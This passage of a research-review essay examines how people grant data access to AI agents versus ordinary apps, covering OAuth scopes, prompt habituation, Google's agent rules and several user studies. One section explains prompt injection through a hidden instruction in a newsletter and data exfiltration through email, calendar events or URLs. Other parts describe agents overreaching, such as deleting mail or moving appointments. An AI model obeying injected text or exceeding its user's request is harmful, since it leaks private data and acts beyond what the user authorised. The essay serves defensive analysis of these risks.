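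Participants said they minded 10% of the approvals they had just given. In a survey at the end, they were "not at all comfortable" with 29% of the permissions the researchers asked about. The difference doesn't show that regret grew, because the final survey also covered older apps and described permissions more concretely, such as access to the person's pictures instead of "storage". The concrete wording may have caused much of the discomfort.

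People can consider a phone permission request more easily than a request for OAuth scopes. An Android prompt often appears in response to something the person has just tapped, it covers one kind of data, and the app may still work if they refuse. An OAuth screen usually appears when someone connects an app, and it may list several scopes before they have used any feature. OAuth access also reaches further, since a company with a grant can fetch mail from the platform's servers while the user's phone is off, and some scopes let it write to other people.

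The prompts in this study were also less like an agent's runtime prompts than they sound. Once a person approved a request, the app did not have to ask again, so each approval was a standing permission. Since Android 11, people can choose "Only this time" for location, the camera and the microphone, and the app must then ask again later. Bonné and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 36 people looked back at moments when apps had used their data. The participants wanted to block about a third of those uses, which suggests that one approval does not reliably predict what people want later.

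### Habituation

Repeated requests bring a different problem, habituation, which is a weakening response to something that happens again and again. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured it among 102 students who used an Android app store that the researchers had secretly built. Each weekday for three weeks, the students installed and ranked three apps, and a screen listed each app's permissions before installation. They had been told to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and they had passed a quiz on these rules.

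At the start, the students rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same style of screen rejected only 55%, while those whose screen kept changing its look, for instance with new colours or animations, still rejected 76%. The students saw fewer than five of these screens a day on average.

The students knew the rule, so installing a forbidden app was a lapse, not a sign that they wanted to share the data. They may also have grown bored or noticed that nothing bad happened when they broke the rule. But that applies to both groups, so the final gap of 21 percentage points between them is good evidence that people stopped looking at a familiar screen.

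Habits may spread between screens that look alike. In *Trained to accept*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) varied a consent dialog shown to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and buttons that stressed the choice made people less likely to consent. Böhme and Köpsell suspect that software licence agreements have taught people to accept anything that resembles one. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a habit carries over, but it varied the dialog and not people's past experience, so the role of licence agreements remains a guess.

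### What to expect when an agent asks

An agent that asks for access only once, when a user connects it, is likely to get most of what it requests. Its users have usually already decided that they want it, just as Egelman's participants had already decided to log in. They will probably judge its access by the task they have in mind, so someone who connects an agent to summarise their mail may not notice that it can also send mail. Google's wording will probably help a little, because "Send email on your behalf" is much clearer than Facebook's old line about posting.

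A separate checkbox for each permission would probably lead some people to keep the agent from sending or deleting, without persuading many more to connect it. The effect could be weaker than on Facebook, because people tend to refuse permissions that look unnecessary, and few of the permissions an agent requests will look that way.

An agent that asks before each action should get more thoughtful answers at first, because each prompt is specific and often concerns something the person has just requested. But an agent sorting an inbox could produce more prompts in a few minutes than Vance's students saw in a day. Varying the names and messages in each prompt may not keep people alert, since the permissions on the students' screens also changed from app to app and their attention still fell. About a third of those screens involved a forbidden app, so if nearly all of an agent's requests are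 harmless, people have even less reason than the students to keep checking, although worry about a wrong email reaching their employer might keep them careful for longer.

Better prompts may help. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 16 people rated a new consent design for agents' tool calls higher than a baseline design for understanding, speed and lack of disruption. They gave their ratings right after the tasks, so the ratings don't show whether they would still read the prompts weeks later.

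People who tire of the prompts can also choose "Always allow" where the product offers it. That one approval covers later uses, and like the Android users in Bonné and colleagues' study, they might have refused some of those uses if asked.

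## What an OAuth scope limits when the software chooses its own actions

When Balash and colleagues asked Google users why an app's access didn't worry them, a common answer was that the app needed it. This is a sensible way to judge an ordinary app. Someone who connects a scheduling app can't see its code, but they know what it is for, so they have a fair idea of what it will do with their calendar. They can predict much less from an agent's purpose. If that difference is large enough, approving the same scopes for an app and for an agent involves two quite different decisions, even though the screen and the click are the same.

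Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, argue that permissions granted at installation suit agents much less well than conventional apps. Such a permission makes sense when somebody already knows what data the software will need. An agent usually works that out during the task, from the request and from what its tools return, so nobody can list the data in advance. Wu and colleagues accept that a one-time permission may still suit OAuth sign-in for agents, but they object to relying on it for everything the agent does afterwards.

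Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) makes a similar distinction, describing the company's older programming interfaces as "designed for deterministic app calls" and its newer tools as built for "dynamic agent workflows". A deterministic program takes the same steps whenever it receives the same input.

OAuth scopes limit an agent as they limit an app, so an agent and an app with the same scopes could in principle do the same damage. But users are much less able to predict which parts of that access the agent will use.

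### One request under one grant

Suppose Maya asks an agent to clear out the newsletters she doesn't read and arrange lunch with Priya next week. The agent has permission to read and delete any message in her Gmail, send email from her account, and edit events on all her calendars. Maya has also approved the same scopes for an ordinary scheduling app. The app doesn't need all of them, but many real apps request too much.

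To arrange a lunch with the app, Maya enters Priya's address and the length of the meeting. The app finds free times in the calendar, emails them to Priya, waits for a reply and adds the event. The agent starts with only Maya's one-sentence request.

| Permission | What the scheduling app does | What the agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Looks for replies to its own invitations | Searches for newsletters, checks which are unread, and reads old messages to work out which Priya Maya means |
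| Send mail | Sends an invitation from a template | Writes to Priya in its own words, and emails mailing lists to unsubscribe |
| Delete mail | Nothing | Deletes whatever it takes to be a newsletter |
| Edit events | Adds the lunch at a free time | Adds the lunch, and perhaps moves another appointment to make room |

The app would do much the same for next month's lunch, but the agent's actions depend on several judgements, beginning with what counts as a newsletter. If it deletes every message with an unsubscribe link, it could delete a shop's advertisement, a school's weekly bulletin and a notice from Maya's bank. It might also decide that clearing out newsletters includes unsubscribing from them, which can mean sending emails in Maya's name.

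If Priya can only have lunch on Wednesday, when Maya has a dentist's appointment, the agent could ask Maya what to do, move the appointment, or tell Priya that Maya can't come because of the dentist. The last two would probably be overreach, meaning an action or a use of data beyond what Maya asked for. The scopes can't separate overreach from the work she wanted, because moving the appointment and adding the lunch are both edits to calendar events. Only her request can separate them, and she hadn't written it when she approved the access.

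The scheduling app could surprise Maya too. A bug could delete her mail, or a new owner could release a version that searches it for marketing data, and the scopes would allow both. But someone would have to make a mistake in the program or change it, and the same fault would probably affect many users, giving researchers and the platform a chance to notice. An agent might do something odd once, in a single account, and not do it again when she repeats the request.

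The example also shows why over-permissioning is hard to measure for agents. Maya asked for help with the lunch and the newsletters in one sentence, but only the newsletters require permission to delete mail. Comparing the scopes with a product description, as Li and colleagues did for 62 marketplace apps, is therefore not enough. Researchers could instead judge the access separately for each task, or ask people which kinds of task they meant to hand over.

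### When ordinary apps need data

Most ordinary apps also need data at predictable times. Li and colleagues sorted the same 62 apps by when they needed it. Seven needed data only once, while the user was signing up or linking an account. Another 36 needed it when the user did something, such as saving a diagram from Draw.io to Google Drive. The other 19 needed it on a schedule, like a digital picture frame that fetches new photos every day.

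The researchers then searched other marketplaces for apps that didn't fit. Fewer than 3% of the apps they investigated needed access at times that couldn't be scheduled, because another person's action triggered them. Their example is a plugin for Jenkins, a tool that builds and tests software. The plugin runs when a collaborator proposes a change on GitHub, even if the account's owner is offline.

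These figures describe what apps appear to need, which may differ from what they do, and the researchers examined only 11 of the 62 apps while they were running. OAuth also doesn't restrict an app to its usual behavior, so users have always had to trust to some extent that apps will act predictably.

An agent's timing can fit the same patterns. Maya's request is a user action, and a summary of her mail every morning would follow a schedule. An agent that starts work whenever a message arrives is one of the rare exceptions, since anyone who knows her address can trigger it.

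It is harder to predict which data an agent will need. Li and colleagues propose that developers declare when an app needs data and which data it needs, so that software on the user's device can fetch the data, filter it and pass on only what the app declared. A travel app could declare flight confirmations. The developer of a general-purpose agent could honestly declare that the agent needs data when the user makes a request, but would probably have to list the whole mailbox.

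### Operations and consequences

Scopes describe data and operations, such as reading mail or editing events, but people often care more about the consequences. Deleting an old advertisement and deleting the only copy of a contract are the same operation on the same kind of data, and so are emailing a birthday greeting and emailing a builder to accept a £20,000 quote. An ordinary app's purpose helps people predict how it will use its access. For example, a birthday-card app is unlikely to accept a builder's quote.

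Yan (2026) tested how well broad permission levels capture what tools can do, alongside the main experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which is about how people supervise an agent. Yan selected 120 tools from 538 collected across 36 MCP servers. Using each tool's name, description and inputs, three people labelled it with one or more actions it could perform, including reading, creating, deleting, sending and spending money. They agreed closely, scoring 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

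Yan then compared these labels with the results of four automatic methods. The "OAuth-style" method assigned each tool to a read, write or admin level and gave it that level's action labels.

| Method | Exactly the same labels as people | Same main action as people |
|---|---|---|
| A language model given the definitions | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keywords in the name or description | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Labels copied from the most similar tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |
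| OAuth-style levels | 16.7% | 75.8% |

The OAuth-style method matched people's labels exactly for 20 of the 120 tools, and the language model did so for 87. But the OAuth-style method used three levels that Yan defined. Google's real scopes are finer in places, with one for sending mail and another for reading it, and might have done better on email tools. The OAuth-style method also identified the main action about as often as the keywords did. It mostly had difficulty matching the full set of labels, probably because a level as broad as "write" covers several actions that a particular tool can't perform.

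Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the language model's instructions. On the other 100, the model matched people exactly 69.0% of the time. The set was chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so scores on a typical selection might be higher. It also contained more tools for developers and databases than most people would connect to an assistant. The annotators didn't run the tools or read their code, so the labels show only what each tool's description suggests it does.

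The test is therefore decent evidence that a coarse permission level leaves out much of the information a tool's description reveals, but it doesn't show that people would make better decisions if a consent screen included that information.

A platform also couldn't simply replace scopes with a model's labels. Scopes are crude, but the platform can enforce them without relying on a model to interpret them. Yan simulated rules that each blocked one type of action, and the model's mistakes let through 14% of the tools that a rule should have stopped. When Yan had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, five of them received different action labels on different runs. Yan concludes that the method isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself.

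Even perfect labels would describe only the tool, so a tool that sends email would have the same label whether the message goes to Priya or to Maya's employer. Maya could see the difference only in a prompt shown at runtime.

### Instructions that arrive by email

An agent may read text written by people who want to misuse the agent. Suppose one of Maya's newsletters contains a line in white text on a white background, telling any AI assistant to find her latest invoice and forward it to a stranger. The scheduling app would ignore the line because its code doesn't treat sentences in emails as instructions. A language model receives both the newsletter and Maya's request as text, and may follow the hidden instruction.

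This is prompt injection, which security researchers have already demonstrated on real assistants. Wu and colleagues add that developers often give agents unrestricted access to data and tools, including ones the current request doesn't need. An attacker whose instructions the agent follows can use all of them. For example, an agent doesn't need permission to read a mailbox to find a newsletter, but if it has that permission, the attacker can use it too.

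Other tools can influence an agent in the same way. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a travel booking tool directs the agent to supply a passport number for a domestic flight that doesn't require one. The tool might be malicious or just faulty. A vague description can lead to the same result if the model misunderstands which details the tool needs.

A consent screen shows whose app is requesting access. For an ordinary app, most of the risk comes from the developer's honesty and competence. An agent's actions can also depend on people who email its user or write the descriptions of its tools, and the screen doesn't list them. A user could check the developer's name and read every scope without realizing that the agent might follow instructions in a newsletter, because even years of approving ordinary apps would not have taught them to ask about that.

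Prompt injection also makes it more useful to refuse a scope. An instruction to ignore suspicious emails works only if the model follows it, and prompt injection can prevent that. If Maya has refused permission to send mail, Google's servers will reject the agent's requests to send it, whatever text a newsletter contains. Checkboxes like those in Wang and colleagues' Facebook experiment could therefore protect people more with an agent than with an app, if they know which boxes matter.

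### Reading combined with sending

An agent that can only read Maya's mail may give her a misleading summary, and one that can only send mail may embarrass her but has few secrets to reveal. An agent that can do both can take in a hostile instruction from one email and send her private information out in another. That information could give access to her other accounts, because many services send password-reset links by email. If the agent can also delete mail, it could remove the evidence.

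The scheduling app has the same combination of permissions, but to exploit it an attacker would normally have to work for the developer, break into the developer's systems or find a flaw in the program. An attacker might be able to exploit the agent's permissions with just a well-written email.

A consent screen lists reading and sending on separate lines, so users have to work out for themselves what the permissions allow together. Sometimes the permissions appear on different screens. Maya might connect an agent to her email in March and to a work chat service in June, approving each on a different platform's page. Neither page would show that the agent could copy her email into the chat once both were connected.

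An agent without permission to send mail may still be able to send private information to outsiders. If it can read mail and edit calendar events, it could put that information in an event's title or description, which outside guests can normally see. Some agents can also open web pages, and the address of a page can carry information to whoever runs the site.

All this describes what could happen. It doesn't mean people are careless when they approve both permissions, since an assistant that answers email has to read messages and send replies. But someone who judges each permission by whether the assistant needs it will approve both and may never consider what they allow together.

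### Mail clients and automation rules

A sceptic could reply that people have lived with this kind of access for years. A mail client such as Thunderbird can read and delete any message in an account and send new ones. Filters and forwarding rules run when the user is away. Spam filters use machine learning to classify messages by their contents, and most people are content to let them.

Apps had broad access before AI agents, and users never had much control over how apps used it. Users infer how a mail client will behave from its purpose and reputation, and they are usually right.

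They are usually right because other things limit what these programs do. Thunderbird sends a message when its user presses send. A forwarding rule works unattended, but its owner chose both the condition and the action. A stranger who guesses the condition can trigger the rule, but can't make it do anything else. A spam filter makes its own judgements, as an agent does, but its mistakes usually just put a message in the wrong folder.

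A general-purpose agent with broad scopes can choose among many actions without anyone pressing a button for each. Its developer can restore some of the missing limits by adding runtime prompts or by giving it fewer tools. An agent that can only read newsletters and label them would be close to an email filter, so agents differ from simpler software in degree.

If an existing mail client adds a button that lets a language model handle the inbox, the model may be able to use a grant that the user approved years earlier for a program they operated by hand. The user won't necessarily see a new consent screen if the scopes stay the same.

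A human assistant may be a better precedent for an AI agent. Gmail and Outlook let people delegate a mailbox to someone else, who reads the messages, uses judgement and can fall for a forged request. But people usually know the assistant they choose, and can explain what they want and hold the assistant responsible afterwards. Clicking through consent screens does little to prepare people for deciding whether to delegate a mailbox in this way.

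### Google's separate rules for agents

Google's terms now distinguish apps from agents. On 24 November 2026, Google published the Workspace AI Tools Addendum for developers whose software connects to Gmail, Calendar and its other Workspace products. From 1 February 2027, software must use Google's own MCP servers if it "is or is driven by an AI Agent", according to the text quoted in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026). The clause also covers software driven by an AI model or by a service that uses one. *Google Moves Workspace Agents to MCP on Feb 1* (gabrielanhaia, 2026), a developer's post, gives Google's command-line tool as a second permitted route.

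Developers may not disguise an agent as something else. If they break the rules, Google can restrict the software's access or suspend their account. The rule depends on whether AI drives the software, not on how much data is involved, so an ordinary backup program or a fixed script can carry on as before, even if it reads every message in the mailbox.

When Smith examined the public Gmail server in late November, an agent could use it to search and read mail, create drafts, apply labels and move messages to the trash. The agent couldn't use it to send, reply to or forward mail, or to edit a draft it had created. The Calendar server let an agent create, change and delete events.

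Through these servers, Maya's agent could still throw away the school bulletin or move her dentist's appointment. But it could only draft its message to Priya, so Maya could read it before sending it. If a newsletter contained an instruction to forward her invoice, the worst result in Gmail would be a strange draft. Google also advertises built-in user confirmations, logs of agents' actions and controls for administrators.

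The draft-only limit therefore deals with much of the danger of combining reading with sending, but it comes from the agent's list of tools, not its OAuth scopes. Google's gmail.compose scope covers both drafting and sending, so the consent screen may list sending as a permission even if the agent can only write drafts. A user who refuses for that reason would be refusing a capability the agent doesn't currently have.

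The limit could also disappear without the user noticing. Google advertises that agents get improvements to its tools automatically, so they could gain a sending tool if Google adds one to the public server. If a user has already approved a scope that covers sending, the agent might be able to use the new tool without another consent screen.

Some developers already have access to tools for sending email. According to Google's documentation, as quoted by Smith, these tools "require partner access and aren't generally available". Anthropic's connector for Claude is advertised as able to send, reply to and forward email, which Smith takes as a sign that large AI companies get more access than independent developers do. At the time of the article, Google hadn't said who qualified or when the tools would be available to everyone else.

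Two agents with identical scopes could thus have different powers because of an arrangement between their makers and Google. Users have no obvious way to learn about this arrangement from the consent screen. Without published criteria, they can't tell whether partner access reflects a safety check or a business deal. If the makers of the most popular agents all become partners, the draft-only limit will protect relatively few people.

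The addendum's rules on data may matter more to people who do end an agent's access. Smith reports that developers may process Workspace data only for active tasks the user has authorised, and must delete it when the user disconnects. Disconnecting an agent should therefore remove data that an ordinary app may keep. People who forget about old grants won't benefit from that rule, but they could benefit from another that lets Google set a 30-day limit on how long developers keep search indexes, user profiles and similar material built from the data. The terms also ban using the data to train AI models.

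Much depends on whether Google can identify the agents. Classification begins when the developer ticks a box to declare that the software uses AI. The definitions are broad, and Smith thinks they plausibly cover a personal script that passes someone's inbox to a language model. They might also cover a mail client that adds an AI feature for answering messages, in which case the client would count as an agent, a distinction its developer had never had to consider.

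The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* describes a quick backlash from developers and business customers, who said the change could make it harder to build agents that use business data. Some of the problems are visible in the tool lists. As Smith points out, an agent can't revise a draft reply after its user comments on it, so it has to create a second draft and leave the first behind. An agent using the public Drive server can write a report but can't move it to the right folder or share it with colleagues.

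An independent developer who returns to the older interface to avoid these gaps breaks the terms. Agents that use it will also face Google's standard usage limits, even if the developer has paid for higher ones. Google will charge for paid MCP use from the first call, starting on 1 April 2027, according to gabrielanhaia.

Google had given a safety reason in May. Its *agent tools and security updates for workspace developers* (2026) named "unintended large-scale data egress", meaning large amounts of data leaving accounts by accident, as a risk of agents. That is a reasonable worry about software that reads whole mailboxes and decides what to do next. But Google also sells Gemini, which competes with the agents Google is restricting, and the addendum forbids developers from using Workspace data to build a rival to Workspace. The rules, which take away some developers' ability to send email,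 could both reduce a real risk and strengthen Google's position.

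## Scenario studies of the data people let an agent use

Nobody can list in advance all the data an agent will need, so its developer could have it request each item when a task requires it. Wu and colleagues tested how people might answer such requests by having participants decide which data an assistant could share. Yan instead had people approve or deny an agent's actions.

The researchers recruited 205 adults in the United States through Prolific and excluded two whose responses were invalid. Participants had the job of training a future personal assistant, simulated on a website. They answered five questions about which tools and data the assistant needed for a request, and 20 about whether it could share particular data. In five of those 20, the assistant also requested data that the task didn't need.

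Each permission question had four possible answers: "Yes, always share", "Yes, but ask me next time", "No, but ask me next time" and "No, never share". The first and last are standing decisions, while the other two mean the user will be asked again.

### Email, calendars and files

The answers differed by tool and by task. These are the rates for data that the tool did need:

| Tool and type of task | Always share | Yes, ask next time | No, ask next time | Never share |
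|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, work | 27.7% | 53.6% | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| Email, travel | 34.4% | 50.8% | 9.0% | 5.7% |
| Calendar, work | 43.8% | 47.4% | 5.6% | 3.2% |
| Calendar, travel | 43.9% | 43.9% | 5.3% | 6.9% |
| Calendar, health | 54.8% | 35.5% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Cloud drive, work | 22.6% | 64.5% | 7.3% | 5.6% |
| Cloud drive, travel | 17.8% | 56.3% | 9.6% | 16.4% |
| Cloud drive, social | 27.9% | 54.1% | 13.1% | 4.9% |

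People rarely refused the assistant access to their data, and differed mostly over whether they wanted it to ask again. They were least worried about calendars, as were the app users Balash and colleagues studied. They were most careful about the cloud drive in travel tasks, where the assistant always asked for documents such as passport scans and visa records.

Participants approved 81% of requests for work email, but only about a third of those approvals were "always share". An OAuth consent screen has no option for "yes, but ask me next time", so someone who wants that for their work email has to refuse the connector or give it a lasting grant. Some of the lasting grants in people's accounts may therefore be broader than those people would have chosen. But asking for future prompts was no burden to the participants, because the study ended after 18 minutes and they never had to answer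 them.

### Sharing more than the task needs

Besides over-permissioning, Wu and colleagues counted under-permissioning, in which participants withheld data that the request needed. Of the participants, 97.0% shared unneeded data at least once, and 91.1% withheld needed data at least once.

The paper concludes that over-permissioning was much more common, but its figures make it hard to tell by how much. It reports that 90% of participants over-permissioned on at least 15.4% of the requests they encountered, and that 18.7% of participants answered at least 90% of requests appropriately. The two figures can't both be true of the same requests. Anyone who over-permissioned on at least 15.4% of them answered fewer than 85% appropriately, so at most 10% of participants could have reached 90%. Perhaps the 15.4% refers only to requests for unneeded data.

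Over-permissioning isn't always dangerous. People shared the name of a workspace, such as a Slack workspace, in 88.9% of the cases where the task didn't need it, but sharing that name would seldom do much harm. They were more guarded with sensitive data, and withheld their Social Security number in about 46% of cases even though the task required it.

The study also compared these decisions with participants' own views of what each request needed:

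| Did the task need the data? | Did the participant think so? | Decisions to share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 88.9% |
| Yes | No | 67.1% |
| No | Yes | 78.4% |
| No | No | 37.6% |

When participants wrongly thought that the task needed the data, they shared it about 78% of the time (78.2% in the paper's text, 78.4% when the rates in its table are added up). Wu and colleagues take this to mean that many people believe the agent even when it is wrong. But these participants had made the same mistake themselves, so they could instead have been following their own judgement.

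Participants shared unneeded data half as often when they recognised that the task didn't need it. People who approve whatever appears would have shared it at the same rate in both cases. The difference fits the habit of accepting access because it seems necessary, and it suggests that people could avoid much of the unnecessary access they grant if they knew what a task required. But participants still shared 38% of the data they had correctly judged unneeded. Some may have approved out of habit, and others may not have minded sharing it.

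The assistant's mistakes also seemed to make people warier. There were 15 questions in which it requested only needed data and five in which it also requested unneeded data. In the first set, 68% of participants chose "never share" at least once, compared with 79% in the second, even though they had fewer chances to choose it there. The share who chose "always share" at least once fell from 83% to 74%, but this is weaker evidence, because the share would probably have fallen anyway with fewer questions.

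The paper gives two figures for how many people ever chose "always share", 95.1% and 82.8%. The 82.8% comes from the questions in which the assistant requested only needed data, where 17.2% of participants never chose "always share". The paper doesn't explain the 95.1%. It appears just after a sentence that groups "always share" and "never share" together as permissions from which the assistant can learn, so it may count everyone who gave either answer at least once. It could instead count "always share" across all 20 questions, but that seems unlikely, because most of the people who never chose it for needed data would then have had to choose it when the assistant was making mistakes.

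Even the lower figure overstates how much people wanted standing permissions, because it counts every participant who gave even one such answer. On average, participants chose "always share" for 33.8% of the data and "never share" for 10.7%.

### How far to trust the answers

Before the permission questions, the researchers asked participants how important privacy was to them and what worried them about it, so that they would answer as carefully as they might when training a real assistant. Every permission question also warned that the assistant or its tools might collect incorrect or unnecessary data. Someone connecting an agent to Gmail in a hurry sees neither the privacy questions nor the warnings, and would probably share more.

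On the other hand, the data was imaginary, so people may have shared it more freely than they would their own passports or inboxes. The instruction to train the assistant could also have encouraged standing permissions, since those gave it something to learn. These influences could bias the results in different directions, so the real rate of over-permissioning could be higher or lower.

A study of phone apps gives some idea of how well such answers match real behaviour. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, collected 14,682 decisions from 307 smartphone users in the United States and Britain. Some of the Android users also looked up what they had allowed on their own phones. They had granted 472 permissions and approved 77% of these in the study, so their answers were a fair but imperfect guide to what they had allowed. There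 is no similar check on the answers about agents.

Many participants in the agent study answered very consistently. In work tasks, for example, about half would have allowed everything or refused everything. Either a habit or a firm preference would produce this pattern. People who knew AI tools well chose "always share" more often, but Wu and colleagues don't report how the same people treated OAuth apps, so their results can't show whether anyone carried the behaviour over from those apps.

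### A model that answers for the user

Wu and colleagues expect people to tire of answering so many requests, so they built a model to answer for them. A language model predicts a person's next decision from their past decisions, age group, education and attitudes to AI and privacy. It also uses suggestions from collaborative filtering, which draws on the choices of people with similar past decisions.

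The combined model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Of the 7,563 decisions in the data, 5,244 were approvals, so predicting approval every time would have been right 69% of the time. Without any of a person's past decisions, the model was right 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than always predicting approval. With decisions from one to four earlier requests, it was right 77.7% of the time.

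The model's data included only "always share" and "never share" answers, although people chose one of the two options to be asked again more than half the time. The model therefore can't predict when someone would rather decide again next time, which was the most common answer for work email. It can leave a decision to the user when its confidence is low. With a strict confidence threshold, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it answered only about a quarter of the requests. It did better on calendars (92.0%) than on cloud drives (76.4%), where people's wishes depend more on what is in the file.

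Such a model could learn to over-permission, because its accuracy score doesn't penalize this. If a person always shares data that a task doesn't need, predicting that they will share it again counts as correct. The model would then share the data without showing the person a request, so they would lose the chance to notice that the task doesn't need it. Collaborative filtering could also spread one group's carelessness to other people with similar records. But the model often wrongly withheld sensitive data, including 87.5% of the payment details that people were willing to share, so it would probably copy over-permissioning mainly for everyday data.

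The phone study, by Groschupp and colleagues, tested this more directly. Participants decided whether to allow apps' permission requests and wrote short statements of their privacy preferences, which a language model used to make the same decisions. Some requests brought no apparent benefit, or had nothing to do with the app or what the person was doing. People refused only 55% of these. Using their statements, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused about 87%, so it avoided most of their unnecessary approvals. A model from the French company Mistral did less well. The share of cases in which it allowed a pointless request that the person had refused rose from 4.4% without the statements to 8.8% with them.

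The difference from Wu's approach probably comes from the task, since Groschupp and colleagues told their models to weigh security as well as the user's wishes, while Wu and colleagues judged theirs by whether it matched the user's answers. A permission assistant that aims only to match people's choices will tend to copy their mistakes. One that also judges what a task needs may correct some of those mistakes but sometimes overrule a real preference.

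In 326 cases where a participant had allowed access and GPT-4o had refused it, the participant agreed with the model 60% of the time after reading its reasons. When the participant had refused access and the model had allowed it, the participant agreed only 27% of the time. Many of the approvals therefore weren't firm preferences. But the researchers point out that they can't tell whether the model's explanations were correct or just persuasive.

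People's stated views on privacy are a poor substitute for their past decisions. In *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) gave nine language models people's demographics, experience with AI and privacy attitudes, and asked them to predict the same people's answers in five studies, including the one on agents. The best model was right 40.4% of the time, which is not comparable with the 66.9% above because most of these questions had four or five possible answers instead of two. People with a lot of AI experience were the hardest to predict, perhaps because the models overestimated how much they would share.

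### When the agent decides whether to ask

A prediction model is meant to spare people unnecessary prompts. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025, revised 2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested how people feel about an agent that asks only when it detects a risk.

The 450 participants, all in the United States, supplied real details of their lives, including three things they wouldn't want colleagues or relatives to know. The researchers put these details into notes and Google Calendar entries for an agent. The agent then spoke for the participant in a text chat, either with two simulated colleagues about the week's work or with two simulated relatives about a family trip.

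The experiment randomly varied whether the agent could use all of the participant's information, everything except the private items, or none of it. It also randomly varied whether participants approved every message before the agent sent it, approved only messages that a detector had flagged as sensitive, or just watched. Afterwards, participants rated the agent on seven-point scales.

Among people who approved every message, full access raised privacy concern by about 2.1 points compared with no access, and by 1.4 points compared with access that left out the private items. It also lowered trust and willingness to use the agent by roughly a point each. When the agent had full access, people were 0.8 points less concerned and 0.5 points more trusting if it asked only about flagged messages than if it asked about all of them. They were also 0.7 points more willing to use it, but chance could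 explain that difference. An agent that never asked got about the same ratings as one that always did.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that selective prompts soften people's reaction to an agent that uses their data by making them feel more in control. But only three of the six statistical tests of this softening were significant. The estimates also imply that, when the agent had no personal data, selective prompts left people about a point more concerned than constant prompts did. The gap in concern between full access and no access narrowed partly because of this increase.

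The results on noticing leaks matter more for runtime prompts. With full access, the agent revealed at least one private item for every participant. Yet 37% of them said afterwards that its messages contained no sensitive information, although they had marked the items as private minutes earlier. Some may have seen an item and decided that it didn't matter in context, but many probably missed it.

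The paper reports that selective prompts helped, since 68% of people noticed sensitive information with them, compared with 62% of people who approved every message. With 50 people in each group, that is a difference of three people. Of those who noticed, 28 of 34 in the selective group removed something private, compared with 30 of 31 in the group that approved every message, so slightly more people protected themselves when they had to approve every message.

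Those participants had only about five messages to check, yet 19 of the 50 reported nothing sensitive. Vance and colleagues' students became less careful over three weeks, but people can evidently overlook a private detail even before they get used to the prompts.

Selective prompts also depend on the detector, which raised only three false alarms in 2,250 messages but missed 61 messages that contained private information. The researchers replaced 14 participants after detector errors, 11 of whom had never received a correct alert, so the detector worked at least once for everyone included in the results. People who experienced a missed alert generally trusted the agent less.

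The researchers, not the participants, chose how much access the agent had. They explained it to the participants, who then watched the agent use it. The participants' ratings show that people care about an agent's access when they understand it, but they don't establish whether the same people would have unticked a box on a consent screen.

### The missing comparison with an ordinary app

Searches of the preprint site arXiv found no study comparing how similar people respond to an ordinary app and to an AI agent with the same access, although one may exist elsewhere. The closest experiments compare AI with a person.

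In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 169 people in the United States scenarios in which someone shares private information. Participants judged nine versions of each message, which differed in how much detail they gave and how clearly they identified the person concerned. The sender's AI assistant shared the message in half the conditions, and the sender did in the other half.

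Using an AI assistant had no significant effect on acceptance overall, but it made people less willing to accept messages that identified someone. Among participants playing the recipient, acceptance of messages that named the person fell by 28 to 30 percentage points when senders shared their own information. When senders shared somebody else's information, it fell by 13 to 15 points, while acceptance of detailed but anonymous messages rose by about 15 points.

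Whether people accept an agent sharing their information apparently depends on what it reveals, and not only on whether they trust agents more or less than people. However, the word "automatically" appeared in the questions about the AI assistant sharing information but not in those about human senders, so participants may have objected to the lack of a final check more than to the AI.

*The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions* (2025) compares people's willingness to share data with a human, a transparent AI system and an opaque one. In an analysis that accounted for privacy concerns, willingness to share with either AI system did not differ significantly from willingness to share with the human.

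There is no direct comparison, so separate studies can only be compared roughly. The phone users allowed 45% of app requests that had no good reason behind them. The participants who trained an assistant shared 38% of unneeded data when they recognised it as unneeded and 78% when they didn't, so their overall rate lies between the two. People clearly often give both apps and assistants more access than they need. But the studies used different people, data and warnings, so these figures can't be used to tell whether an agent makes this more or less likely.

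Researchers could settle whether people approve agents as they do apps by randomly offering them a scheduling app, an agent that only books meetings, or a general-purpose agent. All three would request the same scopes on the same consent screen. The booking agent would match the app's purpose, but only the general-purpose agent would have the open-ended purpose that makes agents difficult to judge. Any difference in approval rates between the app and the booking agent would then come from the use of AI, and any difference between the two agents would come from how much the general one might do.

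## Simulated tasks in which people approve an agent's actions

After people connect an agent, runtime prompts give them another chance to stop it. Several teams have studied how people respond to these prompts, mostly using invented accounts where a bad decision harms nobody.

In the main experiment of Yan's paper on overreach, 113 people supervised an agent through an imaginary day of email, calendar and travel chores. The agent repeatedly tried to do things they hadn't asked for, and Yan counted how often they let it.

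### Three ways to supervise the same agent

Yan recruited people in the United States on 4 and 5 August 2026 and excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. The agent's job was to sort out the participant's inbox and calendar, get them to the airport and finish their trip plans. It followed a script of 18 actions. Eleven served these goals, including adding the trip to the calendar and sending an RSVP to a dinner host. In the other seven, the agent overreached, for example by trying to read private messages or permanently delete an old work timesheet.

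Everyone saw the same plain descriptions of the actions, but the three groups made their decisions differently:

- One group of 34 people approved or refused every action.
- A second group of 44 had help from a language model, which let eight actions through and left the participant to decide the other ten.
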